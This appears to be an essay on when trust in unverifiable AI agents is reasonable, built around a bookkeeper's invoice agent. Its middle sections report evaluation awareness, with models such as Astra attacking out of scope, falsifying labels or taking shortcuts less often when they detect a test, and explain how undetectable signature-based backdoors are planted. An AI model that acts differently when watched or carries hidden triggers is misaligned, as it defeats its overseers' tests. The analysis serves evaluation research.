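# Trusting AI systems that cannot be verified: habit, checking and evidence

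## What it means to trust an AI system, and what it means to check one

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in AI systems. They ask what attitude people take when they depend on software whose aims and inner workings they cannot inspect, and when that attitude is reasonable. These questions have become everyday ones now that offices give whole tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and report back when they finish.

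Suppose a bookkeeper uses such an agent to reconcile invoices. The agent works in batches, matching each invoice with an order and a delivery. It marks those that agree as ready for payment and leaves the rest for her. She can check a batch by matching the original documents again herself, but this takes up much of the time the agent saves. She has no way to check what the agent would do with invoices unlike any she has seen it handle, such as a bill from a supplier who has just changed banks. At first she checked every batch. After finding no errors, she began to skip some, and now she rarely thinks of checking.

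Her trust is habitual, meaning that repeated use has produced it and sustains it without her judging anew that the conditions for trust hold. May she go on trusting out of habit, or must she first establish that the conditions hold? The answer depends largely on what the conditions are. Philosophers disagree about that, and even about whether software is the kind of thing a person can trust.

### Reliance and trust

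To rely on something is to act in a way that will succeed only if it performs as needed. A person can do this whatever their attitude toward it. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) imagines someone who must cross a shaky wooden bridge to escape a tiger. She relies on the bridge but does not trust it. The bookkeeper relies on her agent whenever she releases a payment it has approved, whether or not she feels comfortable doing so.

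Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something more. The best-known test for that extra element comes from Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", which set off much of the modern debate. She wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates this with an alarm clock. When the clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed, but it has not betrayed her, so she had only relied on it. People can also rely on other people without trusting them. The citizens of Königsberg are said to have planned parts of their day around Kant's punctual walks. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, he would have disrupted their plans but not betrayed them.

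On the simplest account, trust is reliance plus a belief. The bookkeeper trusts the agent with a batch if she relies on it and believes that it will get the batch right. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls such accounts "doxastic". They are convenient because reasons for trusting are then reasons for believing, and trusting against the evidence is the same mistake as believing against it. But people also seem to trust without the belief. Parents lend a teenager the car half expecting trouble, hoping that being trusted will lead the teenager to behave better. Paul Faulkner has also pointed to a tension that bears directly on the bookkeeper: if I need evidence before I believe that you will do something, I hardly seem to trust you.

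Baier herself takes the ingredient to be goodwill. We trust people when we count on them to act out of care for us, rather than out of fear or indifferent habit. In her early work, Karen Jones similarly described trust as optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought that we are counting on them will motivate them. Critics reply that we trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

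Jones later dropped goodwill from her account of trust but kept responsiveness. On her later view, and on Faulkner's, the person who trusts expects the other to treat her dependence as a reason to do what she is relying on them to do. Faulkner calls this affective trust. He contrasts it with predictive trust, which is relying on someone and predicting that they will do it. If that prediction fails, the person who trusted is disappointed but not betrayed.

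Katherine Hawley defines trust without reference to motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I merely rely on her, but if we have planned to eat together, I trust her. Hawley defines distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. This definition may be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jason D'Cruz's case of a financier who buys insurance against borrowers' defaults. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to meet it, yet it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

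### The case against trusting software

The invoice agent easily passes the belief test for trust but does not easily pass the others. It has no goodwill toward the bookkeeper, and if anyone has made her a commitment, it is presumably the company that sold the agent.

People have long objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". The European Commission's expert group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, and one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces the objection to the premise that trust involves a human quality that technologies lack.

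Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives perhaps the fullest version of the argument. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *In AI We Trust*, Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. Affective theories require goodwill, which AI cannot have because it has no feelings. Normative theories require the trusted party to bear moral responsibility, and AI cannot. Rational theories treat trust as a prediction from past behaviour. AI easily satisfies these, but Ryan denies that they describe trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy.

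One objection is that people also trust guide dogs and banks, which are not human. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (Al, 2023) replies that trust can help people cope with being vulnerable to others because the other party may respond to it. Al argues that animals and institutions can respond in this way, but narrow AI (a system for specific tasks) cannot. He concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and answer for it. Al and Ryan also worry that if customers speak of trusting the software, the company that made it may escape some of the blame when it fails.

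### The replies

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, thinks that "mere reliance" has become a poor description of how exposed people are to AI systems, from lending algorithms to diagnostic programs. He concedes that exposure alone cannot be enough for trust, since people are exposed to tornadoes but don't resent them. So he adds that AI systems have derived intentionality, meaning that they are directed at things in the world because people design and use them for a purpose. This explains how the agent's work can be about the invoices and how there can be a right way to do it. It does not show that the agent can respond to someone's counting on it, which is what Al wanted.

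A more radical reply is to change the extra ingredient. Philip Nickel proposes that we trust a thing when we give it discretion over something we value and expect it to serve its proper function, and that its designers are to blame if it fails. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò describe "simple trust" as being willing to rely on something and planning to do so without gathering more information about its abilities. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. On any of these accounts, the bookkeeper literally trusts her agent.

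A drawback of these accounts is that the citizens of Königsberg now count as trusting Kant as soon as they stop wondering whether he will appear. Baier's test also needs some repair. Viehoff suggests that full betrayal was never essential. In his examples, a student who misses an online meeting annoys his teacher but hardly betrays her, while a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert feels much more than disappointment. He thinks the cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation. That may be too weak a condition, because an alarm clock that fails for the first time in ten years also reverses an expectation, and the clock was supposed to be the clear case of mere reliance.

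Viehoff's more interesting argument concerns distrust. He treats the dispute as a choice between two concepts of trust and asks which it would be better for people to have. He finds that the choice would matter little if everyone understood the word in the same way, but that it matters more among actual speakers, who mix the two. If only beings with wills and commitments can be trusted, then only they can be distrusted, and the most anyone can do about a piece of software is decline to rely on it. Distrust is more than declining to rely on something. I can decline a busy colleague's help without distrusting her, and someone whose employer requires her to use the invoice agent cannot decline, though she can use it warily and say so. Viehoff judges that keeping the option of distrust is worth some risk of gullibility, especially where large companies supply the technology and their aims may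 differ from those of its users.

He admits that this is partly a guess about how people would behave. He also doubts that talk of trusting software confuses many people about who is responsible for it, citing work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman which found that people who think AI can be assessed in terms of trust are no more likely than others to assign it full moral responsibility. The bookkeeper should sometimes distrust the vendor, as a defender of the narrower concept could still say. But if she doubts how the agent handles credit notes, calling this distrust of the vendor's character describes her doubt only indirectly.

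### What the dispute changes for the bookkeeper

Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, holds that people can trust AI and that the pressing question is whether they should. Most of that question remains even if Ryan and Al are right. If the bookkeeper's attitude is called unchecked reliance rather than trust, she still has to ask whether being used to the agent is reason enough to continue. The name changes neither what wrong payments cost the firm nor the evidence about the agent's competence.

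Checking people's work can offend them, and respect for a colleague is sometimes a reason not to check. The bookkeeper has no such reason to avoid checking software, if the critics are right about what software is.

The other change matters more for habit. Faulkner argues that trusting a person gives them a reason to be trustworthy, and so makes them more likely to be. A new clerk may become more careful because the bookkeeper has stopped watching him work. If Al is right, this doesn't happen with the invoice agent, because the bookkeeper's trust has no effect on how accurately it handles the next batch. She then has one less good reason to trust it before she has evidence that it is reliable.

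This is open to doubt, because Ryan and Al confine their arguments to narrow AI, and an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and adjusts its work to them does not fit that category easily. Jones also allowed in 1996 that one could trust agents "natural or artificial", provided that they had wills. But even if telling the agent how much depends on a batch did improve the result, the bookkeeper would need to find that out, whereas she can presume that telling the clerk would help.

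### Monitoring and calibration

Many philosophers hold that trust is incompatible with constant monitoring. Trusting someone means leaving them some discretion and accepting the risk, so beyond a certain point, more supervision means less trust. Baier called trust a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows him the whole way. By the end of the drive, she no longer seems to trust him.

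Nobody has said exactly how much monitoring is too much for trust, though an occasional glance seems harmless. J. Adam Carter distinguishes limiting the damage from being let down from trying to make being let down less likely. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, but following in a second car seems to displace trust. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper could cap what the agent may approve and still trust it, but if she redid every batch, she would be trusting only her own work. Not everyone accepts that such monitoring is incompatible with trust. Emma Gordon has described cases in which people appear to trust while they monitor compliance.

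If the majority view is right, the bookkeeper's question is harder than it looked, because she must check to establish that the conditions for trust hold, and she suspends her trust while she is seriously checking.

Psychologists mostly avoid this difficulty because they start from another definition. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, trace it to a 1995 model by Roger Mayer and colleagues, for whom trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one is able to monitor it. Monitoring is then a separate matter, and the interesting question is whether the trust is of the right strength. John Lee and Katrina See carried this over to automation with three notions:

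- Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can in fact do. Too much trust leads to misuse of the system and too little to disuse.
- Resolution is how far trust moves when the system's abilities change. If an update makes the agent much worse and the bookkeeper's confidence barely drops, her trust has low resolution.
- Specificity is how finely trust follows the task or situation. She might trust the agent with domestic invoices and withhold trust where currencies differ.

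Calibrated trust is worth aiming for, but it can come about by luck. Baltes and colleagues compare it to what philosophers call well-grounded trust, where the trusted party is trustworthy, and contrast this with justified trust, which has good evidence behind it. Someone who trusts a system because of forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well-grounded. The bookkeeper may be in the opposite position. If her agent happens to be excellent, she will have the right level of trust even if she trusts it out of habit and long ago stopped consulting any evidence. But she cannot tell her situation from that of a colleague whose agent is poor in ways that have not yet shown.

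Baltes and colleagues also warn against inferring trust from behaviour. Some studies have used the share of AI suggestions that programmers accept as a measure of trust. But people also accept suggestions under time pressure, and many developers say they use tools whose accuracy they distrust. Similarly, the bookkeeper may let a batch through unchecked because they trust the agent, or because they are rushing to meet a month-end deadline.

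### What there is to check

To check, or verify, is to get evidence that something is as it should be without relying on the system's own report. The agent's note that all invoices match therefore does not count. The bookkeeper might look for such evidence in several places, and she can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The most direct check is of an output. She compares a batch with the original documents and learns whether that batch is right.

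The bookkeeper can also look into the people behind the system. Several of the philosophers who deny that we can trust machines think trust properly applies to these people. In an example that Freiman takes from Gloria Origgi, someone who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. She could find out how the vendor tests its updates, whether any outside body audits it, and who bears the loss from a wrong payment. The answers bear on how much she stands to lose and how hard the vendor will try to prevent errors, but they won't show her which invoice is wrong. Baier, in her Tanner Lectures on trust, says we should look first at the enterprise that the trust serves, since the members of a death squad may be thoroughly trustworthy colleagues. If the firm has set up its agent to find pretexts for paying small suppliers late, the agent's reliability does not help those suppliers.

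There is also the agent's general disposition, meaning what it would do with any invoice that could reach it, including kinds that have not come up. Correct batches and a careful vendor are evidence about this, but neither settles it, because an agent can match ordinary invoices without error and still mishandle some unusual kind. The bookkeeper relies on that disposition whenever she lets a new batch through unchecked, and the documents in her files cover only batches the agent has already done.

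## Which properties of an AI system can be checked, and where checking stops

Checks on an AI system differ in how much they cover and in who can carry them out. The bookkeeper can compare a batch with the original documents herself. Finding out how the agent would treat future invoices requires other methods, most of which need access, money or expertise that she lacks.

### Comparing an output with an independent source

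A comparison needs an output and a record of the facts that the agent did not produce, such as the bookkeeper's orders and delivery notes. If the two agree, the batch is as accurate as the documents. A supplier who forges a delivery note will fool both her and the agent. Checking doesn't get faster as the agent improves, because a correct batch takes her as long to match as a faulty one.

Many outputs have no such record. If the agent advises her to drop a supplier because it will probably deliver late next year, she can't check that prediction until then.

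The bookkeeper could save time by having the agent explain its decisions. But Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on delegating work to AI agents, warns that an explanation may inform a supervisor or merely win her approval, and that the wording can be the same in both cases. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A reason helps when someone else can test it. If the agent records that it approved an invoice because a particular delivery note lists forty boxes, the bookkeeper can open that one document instead of the whole file. She still has to open it, because the agent may have got the reason wrong too.

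### Testing on sample tasks

To learn about work an agent has not done yet, testers give it tasks with known right answers, or situations that offer a known wrong move, and count the failures. A single failure shows that the system can fail in that way. A low failure rate is evidence about similar tasks, but the strength of that evidence is a statistical question, and the range of similar tasks may be quite narrow.

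OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes a test of whether the model stays within its permitted scope. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting. Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested the same property in a different simulation, which combined hard hacking exercises with internet access that someone seemed to have left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected Astra to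 stay within scope more reliably than it did in the second test. OpenAI warns that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

Running an existing test is fairly easy because a computer can do the scoring. Writing realistic cases takes a lot of work, and nobody can write them all. If an invoice has ten fields with a hundred possible entries each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible invoices, and an agent that handled a million every second would need about three million years to process them. Testers therefore sample, and a sample of ordinary invoices will rarely include one from a supplier that has just changed banks.

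Replaying real work can make the sample more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce the next turn of each while another AI system simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The bookkeeper could do something similar with last year's invoices, but she would learn little from them about a kind of invoice that first appears this year.

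### When the model recognises the test

Tests are informative only if the system behaves in them as it does in actual use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. A model may behave well in response to signs that it is being observed, or badly in response to signs that nothing real is at stake.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They asked the models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. For each model, they then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models tested from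 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Evaluators check this by reading the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and counting how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum effort. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests and do not form a single trend, but other developers have also seen increases. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned tests significantly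 more often than its predecessors.

These counts are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, as Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did. Developers also report that reasoning traces are now less reliable evidence of a model's behaviour than before. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore combined audit transcripts with readings of the model's internal states. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic did not report which way those choices went or how much they changed. Google's report on Gemini 4 leaves a similar gap. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds that evaluation awareness is much higher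 than before and that its effect is unclear.

The limited evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning being in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. By contrast, in an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the prompt gained one line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes these results as very tentative.

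Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar moments of real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' output mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Much seemed to depend on what a model took the test to be for. The success rate was 61.3% in attempts where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% where it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions.

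A customer can't correct for evaluation awareness just by marking down every good score. Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that would not issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model voiced awareness of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo did publish results for Astra, which falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness.

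Bad results are also hard to interpret. In the Institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, which could make its attacks there less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope.

More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring of training and use. According to Infobae, the company also warns that a new generation of models may recognise a test setting as artificial when the previous generation did not. Even in the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

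If the bookkeeper picks a finished batch at random and checks it, the agent could not have recognised it as a test, because the batch was real work when the agent did it. But she learns only about the kinds of invoice that happened to arrive.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes internally instead of its behavior. This requires access to those numbers and some idea of what to look for. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to infer one fact from the model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used probes on six models and distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all of them.

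Inspection can sometimes go further and establish what part of a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Anthropic's internal analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. A list of those actions would not show this awareness.

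All this takes specialists and more access than ordinary customers have. Finding a hidden disposition is also easier than showing that there is none.

Suppose an inspector suspects that the invoice agent approves anything with a certain phrase in the reference line. If he types in the phrase and the agent approves a worthless invoice, he has proved that the agent has this hidden disposition. To prove that it has no such disposition, he would have to rule out every possible input as a trigger. An inspector of the model's internals would also have to rule out every form in which the model might store the disposition, including forms nobody has thought to look for.

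A search that doesn't find a disposition is some evidence that it is absent, provided the search would probably have found it. Researchers can estimate how likely a search is to succeed by planting dispositions and measuring how often their tools find them. The estimate holds for dispositions like the planted ones, but one that arose by accident in training, or that somebody took care to conceal, may be harder to find.

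### Formal proof and undetectable backdoors

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. It requires an exact description of the system, an exact statement of the property and a set of assumptions. For example, a programmer might prove that the payment software around the agent never releases more than 5,000 euros without a person's approval. Such proofs take specialist work and may have to be redone when the software changes. They are also impossible for properties that nobody can state exactly, such as whether the agent handles unusual invoices sensibly, which is what the bookkeeper most wants to know.

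Mathematics can also show where other checks must fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for changing the program's decisions, and keeps a secret key to it. Anyone with the key can reverse a decision by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. In symbols, the backdoored program *h̃* answers +1 or −1, and the key turns any input *x* into a nearby *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained program. An efficient procedure is, roughly, one whose running time does not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger.

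Goldwasser and colleagues prove the most general result, which concerns an examiner who can run the program on any inputs but cannot read its code. They show that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) so that this examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The backdoor uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. Roughly, the altered program checks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input and changes its answer if it finds one. The examiner would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The altered program is therefore as accurate on ordinary applications as the original, and the bank's accuracy tests will not expose the backdoor.

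The proofs cover much less when the examiner can read everything, including the program's parameters and training data. They apply to two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units. In both cases, the trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from.

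The paper's summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, is broader than what it proves. Its proofs about an examiner who can read everything do not cover modern language models, and in the general method such an examiner might be able to see the machinery for checking signatures. The proofs also rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. They do not show that any existing system has a backdoor, or that one could arise without someone planting it.

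A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it by adding random noise to the inputs, if they know roughly how large the secret alterations are. A little further training is less promising, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

The result also makes it harder to certify that a program resists small manipulations of its input. Suppose one program resists them perfectly, and a second has a backdoor that lets someone manipulate it on every input. If no efficient test can tell the two apart, an examiner who relies on such tests to certify the first would also certify the second.

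Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The vendor could prove that it ran an agreed procedure correctly, using random numbers it could not have rigged. But this works only if the customer can specify the procedure and is buying nothing but computing power. The bookkeeper's firm also bought the vendor's expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

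### Auditing the developer

An auditor examines the company behind the system through its documents, test results and staff, and any other access the company grants. The audit may establish whether the company ran the tests it claims, how it responded to bad results, and who can stop a release.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear. AI companies had published many ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. The report pointed out that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. It proposed similar supports for AI, including outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and logs that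 let investigators trace an accident. It also conceded that "not all important claims admit verification".

In 2020, it recommended that a task force research how to conduct and fund audits. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced on-site assessments by Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff are to review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring).

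Such an audit takes weeks of skilled people's time, and the company has to let outsiders see confidential work. The auditors see only what the agreed access and time allow. If they find that a company's evaluations are good, their finding is still limited by whatever those evaluations miss, including evaluation awareness. The audit may also not cover the bookkeeper's product at all, since her vendor may have built the agent on another company's model and added instructions that an audit of that company would not examine.

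### The regress of checks

Each of these checks relies on something it leaves unchecked. The bookkeeper relies on the delivery notes, a proof depends on its assumptions, and the reader of an audit relies on the auditor's competence and independence.

Evaluators of AI also rely heavily on other AI models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was adapting to its graders, and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the replayed tasks looked real. Li and colleagues assume that models answer honestly when asked whether a transcript comes from a test, so a model could defeat the measurement by answering wrongly to conceal its awareness.

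People can check the instruments too. Li and colleagues examined how earlier researchers had measured evaluation awareness and found that 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the real-use transcripts. This could change the ranking of the models under study. They devised a correction, which somebody else could now examine. Each further check brings in another instrument or expert, and nobody can go on checking forever, so every investigation stops at something the investigator accepts unchecked. Philosophers have long asked whether accepting it can be reasonable.

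Some stopping points are better than others. A check is most useful when it would fail for different reasons than the thing being checked. If the bookkeeper has a second agent review the first and both run on the same model, they may misread the same smudged total, while a clerk holding the paper invoice probably won't. What each checker passes on also matters. Lumbroso points out that when agents supervise other agents, everyone further up the chain has to take a bare approval on trust. If the record includes the reason for the approval, anyone with the right knowledge can examine it.

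### Three senses of "cannot be verified"

Some properties of a model cannot be verified by running it, however well the tests are designed. Good behavior on a sample of inputs does not prove good behavior on all the others. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient examiner who can only run the model can rule out a planted backdoor. These limits may not apply to someone who can read the parameters or control the training.

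Other properties cannot be verified yet. The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether someone who can inspect a large language model could establish that it lacks a particular hidden disposition. Researchers' current tools are not good enough for a failed search to show that the disposition is absent. It may be easier to measure how evaluation awareness changes a model's choices, and Anthropic could do this and publish the results, as cheema asks.

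Other people can verify much of what the bookkeeper cannot. Lumbroso describes having AI agents build a mobile application when he knew neither the programming language nor the platform. He could test whether the application did what he wanted. He could also read and challenge the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but only someone who knew the code could verify those reasons. The bookkeeper is in much the same position with her vendor. If the vendor's salesman tells her that nobody can know how the agent treats a supplier who has just changed banks, she can ask whether anyone has tried it on fifty invoices from such suppliers.

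## How trust forms through repetition and habit

The bookkeeper could ask the vendor how the agent treats suppliers who have just changed banks, but only if the question occurs to her, and by now it probably doesn't. She never decided to stop asking such questions. Most people would say that she has got into the habit of trusting the agent, and "habit" here can mean at least four things:

- She expects the next batch to be right because the earlier ones were.
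- She presses the release button when the agent's notice appears, without considering whether to.
- She no longer treats the agent's accuracy as an open question.
- She works in an office where nobody questions the agent, and she has picked up her colleagues' attitude.

Any of these can be present without the others, and they begin and end in different ways.

### Expecting more of the same

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked why people who have eaten bread all their lives expect the next loaf to nourish them. Every argument he could find from past loaves to future ones already assumed that the future would resemble the past, so he attributed the expectation to custom or habit. His evidence was that repetition strengthens the expectation. Reason, he thought, would draw the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred exactly like it, just as a geometer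 who has proved something about one circle need not examine the rest. Yet people expect little after a single case and reach a "firm reliance and security" only after many.

A hundred correct batches are better evidence than one only if the next batch comes from the same kind of source as the others, and Hume asked what entitles anyone to assume that. Whether or not the assumption is justified, Hume plausibly describes how people come to expect another correct batch. Their expectation grows with each uneventful case, even if they never think about what the cases have in common.

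For that reason, trust formed by habit can spread too far. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending a car to an English friend who had recently got his American driving licence in a quiet suburb. In San Francisco, the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still lets him drive alone near home but now goes with him in the city, and expects to relax this rule as the friend improves. Kearns concludes that saying one person trusts another to do something is too vague unless we add the context. The bookkeeper's expectation may be too vague in the same way. If nearly all her batches have held domestic invoices, she has little experience of how the agent handles foreign ones, but she may still feel that it is good with invoices in general.

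A person can keep checking work no matter how strongly they expect it to be right. In her first weeks with the agent, the bookkeeper became almost certain that each batch would be right, but she still checked each one against the documents.

### Acting on a cue

Psychologists mostly use "habit" to mean a kind of behaviour. In a 2007 review, Wendy Wood and David Neal describe habits as learned dispositions to repeat past responses. Someone who has often done the same thing in the same setting comes to repeat it when the setting recurs, even if they no longer have the goal that first led them to do it.

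In 2011, Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they liked it less. The effect disappeared when people watched videos in a meeting room or had to eat with the hand they did not normally use. Their opinion of the popcorn had little influence on how much they ate until something interrupted the routine.

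For the bookkeeper, the cue is the notice that a batch is complete, and the response is to release the payments. After fifty batches, the notice alone may be enough to make her press the button. We can then learn little about her opinion of the agent from the fact that she pressed it. This is another reason not to infer trust from behaviour, as Baltes and colleagues warn. Checking can become automatic too. An observer would record a check even if she opened the delivery note and ticked the "matched" box while thinking about something else.

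Small changes in the surroundings can disrupt habits like this. If the vendor moves the release button, the bookkeeper has to stop and look for it. She may then wonder whether she should press it, or she may just find it and press it.

### Closing the question

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen writes that to trust X to P "is to have an attitude of not questioning that X ...". X can be a person, a rope or a piece of software, and P is whatever the truster needs it to do. He defines trust in a source of information similarly, as an attitude of not questioning the information it provides on a given subject. He presents this as one form of trust, alongside forms that involve goodwill or commitment.

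Someone with this attitude tends to accept immediately that a person or thing will do what it is trusted to do. They also tend to deflect questions about that acceptance. When a batch arrives, the bookkeeper assumes it is right, and if it occurs to her that the agent might have missed a duplicate, she lets the thought go.

Nguyen takes this structure from Richard Holton's theory of resolutions, which builds on Michael Bratman's theory of intentions. Suppose someone decides in the morning to have dinner at a certain restaurant. By evening her appetite and bank balance may have shifted a little, and either change might have affected her choice if she were still choosing. But she has made up her mind, and will reconsider only for something serious, such as a fire at the restaurant. Without such firm intentions, people could not make plans, and they would use up their attention reconsidering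 decisions they had already made. When people foresee temptation, they need a resolution, which is firmer than an ordinary intention. Holton analyses it as an intention to do something together with a second intention not to let the first be deflected.

Nguyen thinks that trust, though not itself a resolution, does a similar job by giving people fixed points outside themselves that they can use without further thought. He is much less confident of the two-tier analysis than of the claim that the unquestioning attitude exists. People deliberately form the resolutions that Holton describes, but a disposition can grow in someone who never meant to acquire it, and this difference matters for habit.

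A person with the attitude can still come to question what she trusts, but she needs a significantly stronger reason than one that merely counts against the belief. Suppose the vendor's newsletter mentions a small fault in another of its products. The bookkeeper would count this slightly against the agent if she were weighing up its reliability, but she is not, so the fault does not affect her trust. A call from a supplier who has received the same payment twice would probably be enough to make her check the agent's work.

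On Nguyen's account, a person who trusts is disposed not to start considering the evidence, whereas a biased person considers it but gives some of it too little weight. Several small warnings might therefore each be too weak to reopen the question of whether to trust, even if anyone who added them together would be worried. Whether this attitude can be reasonable is a separate issue.

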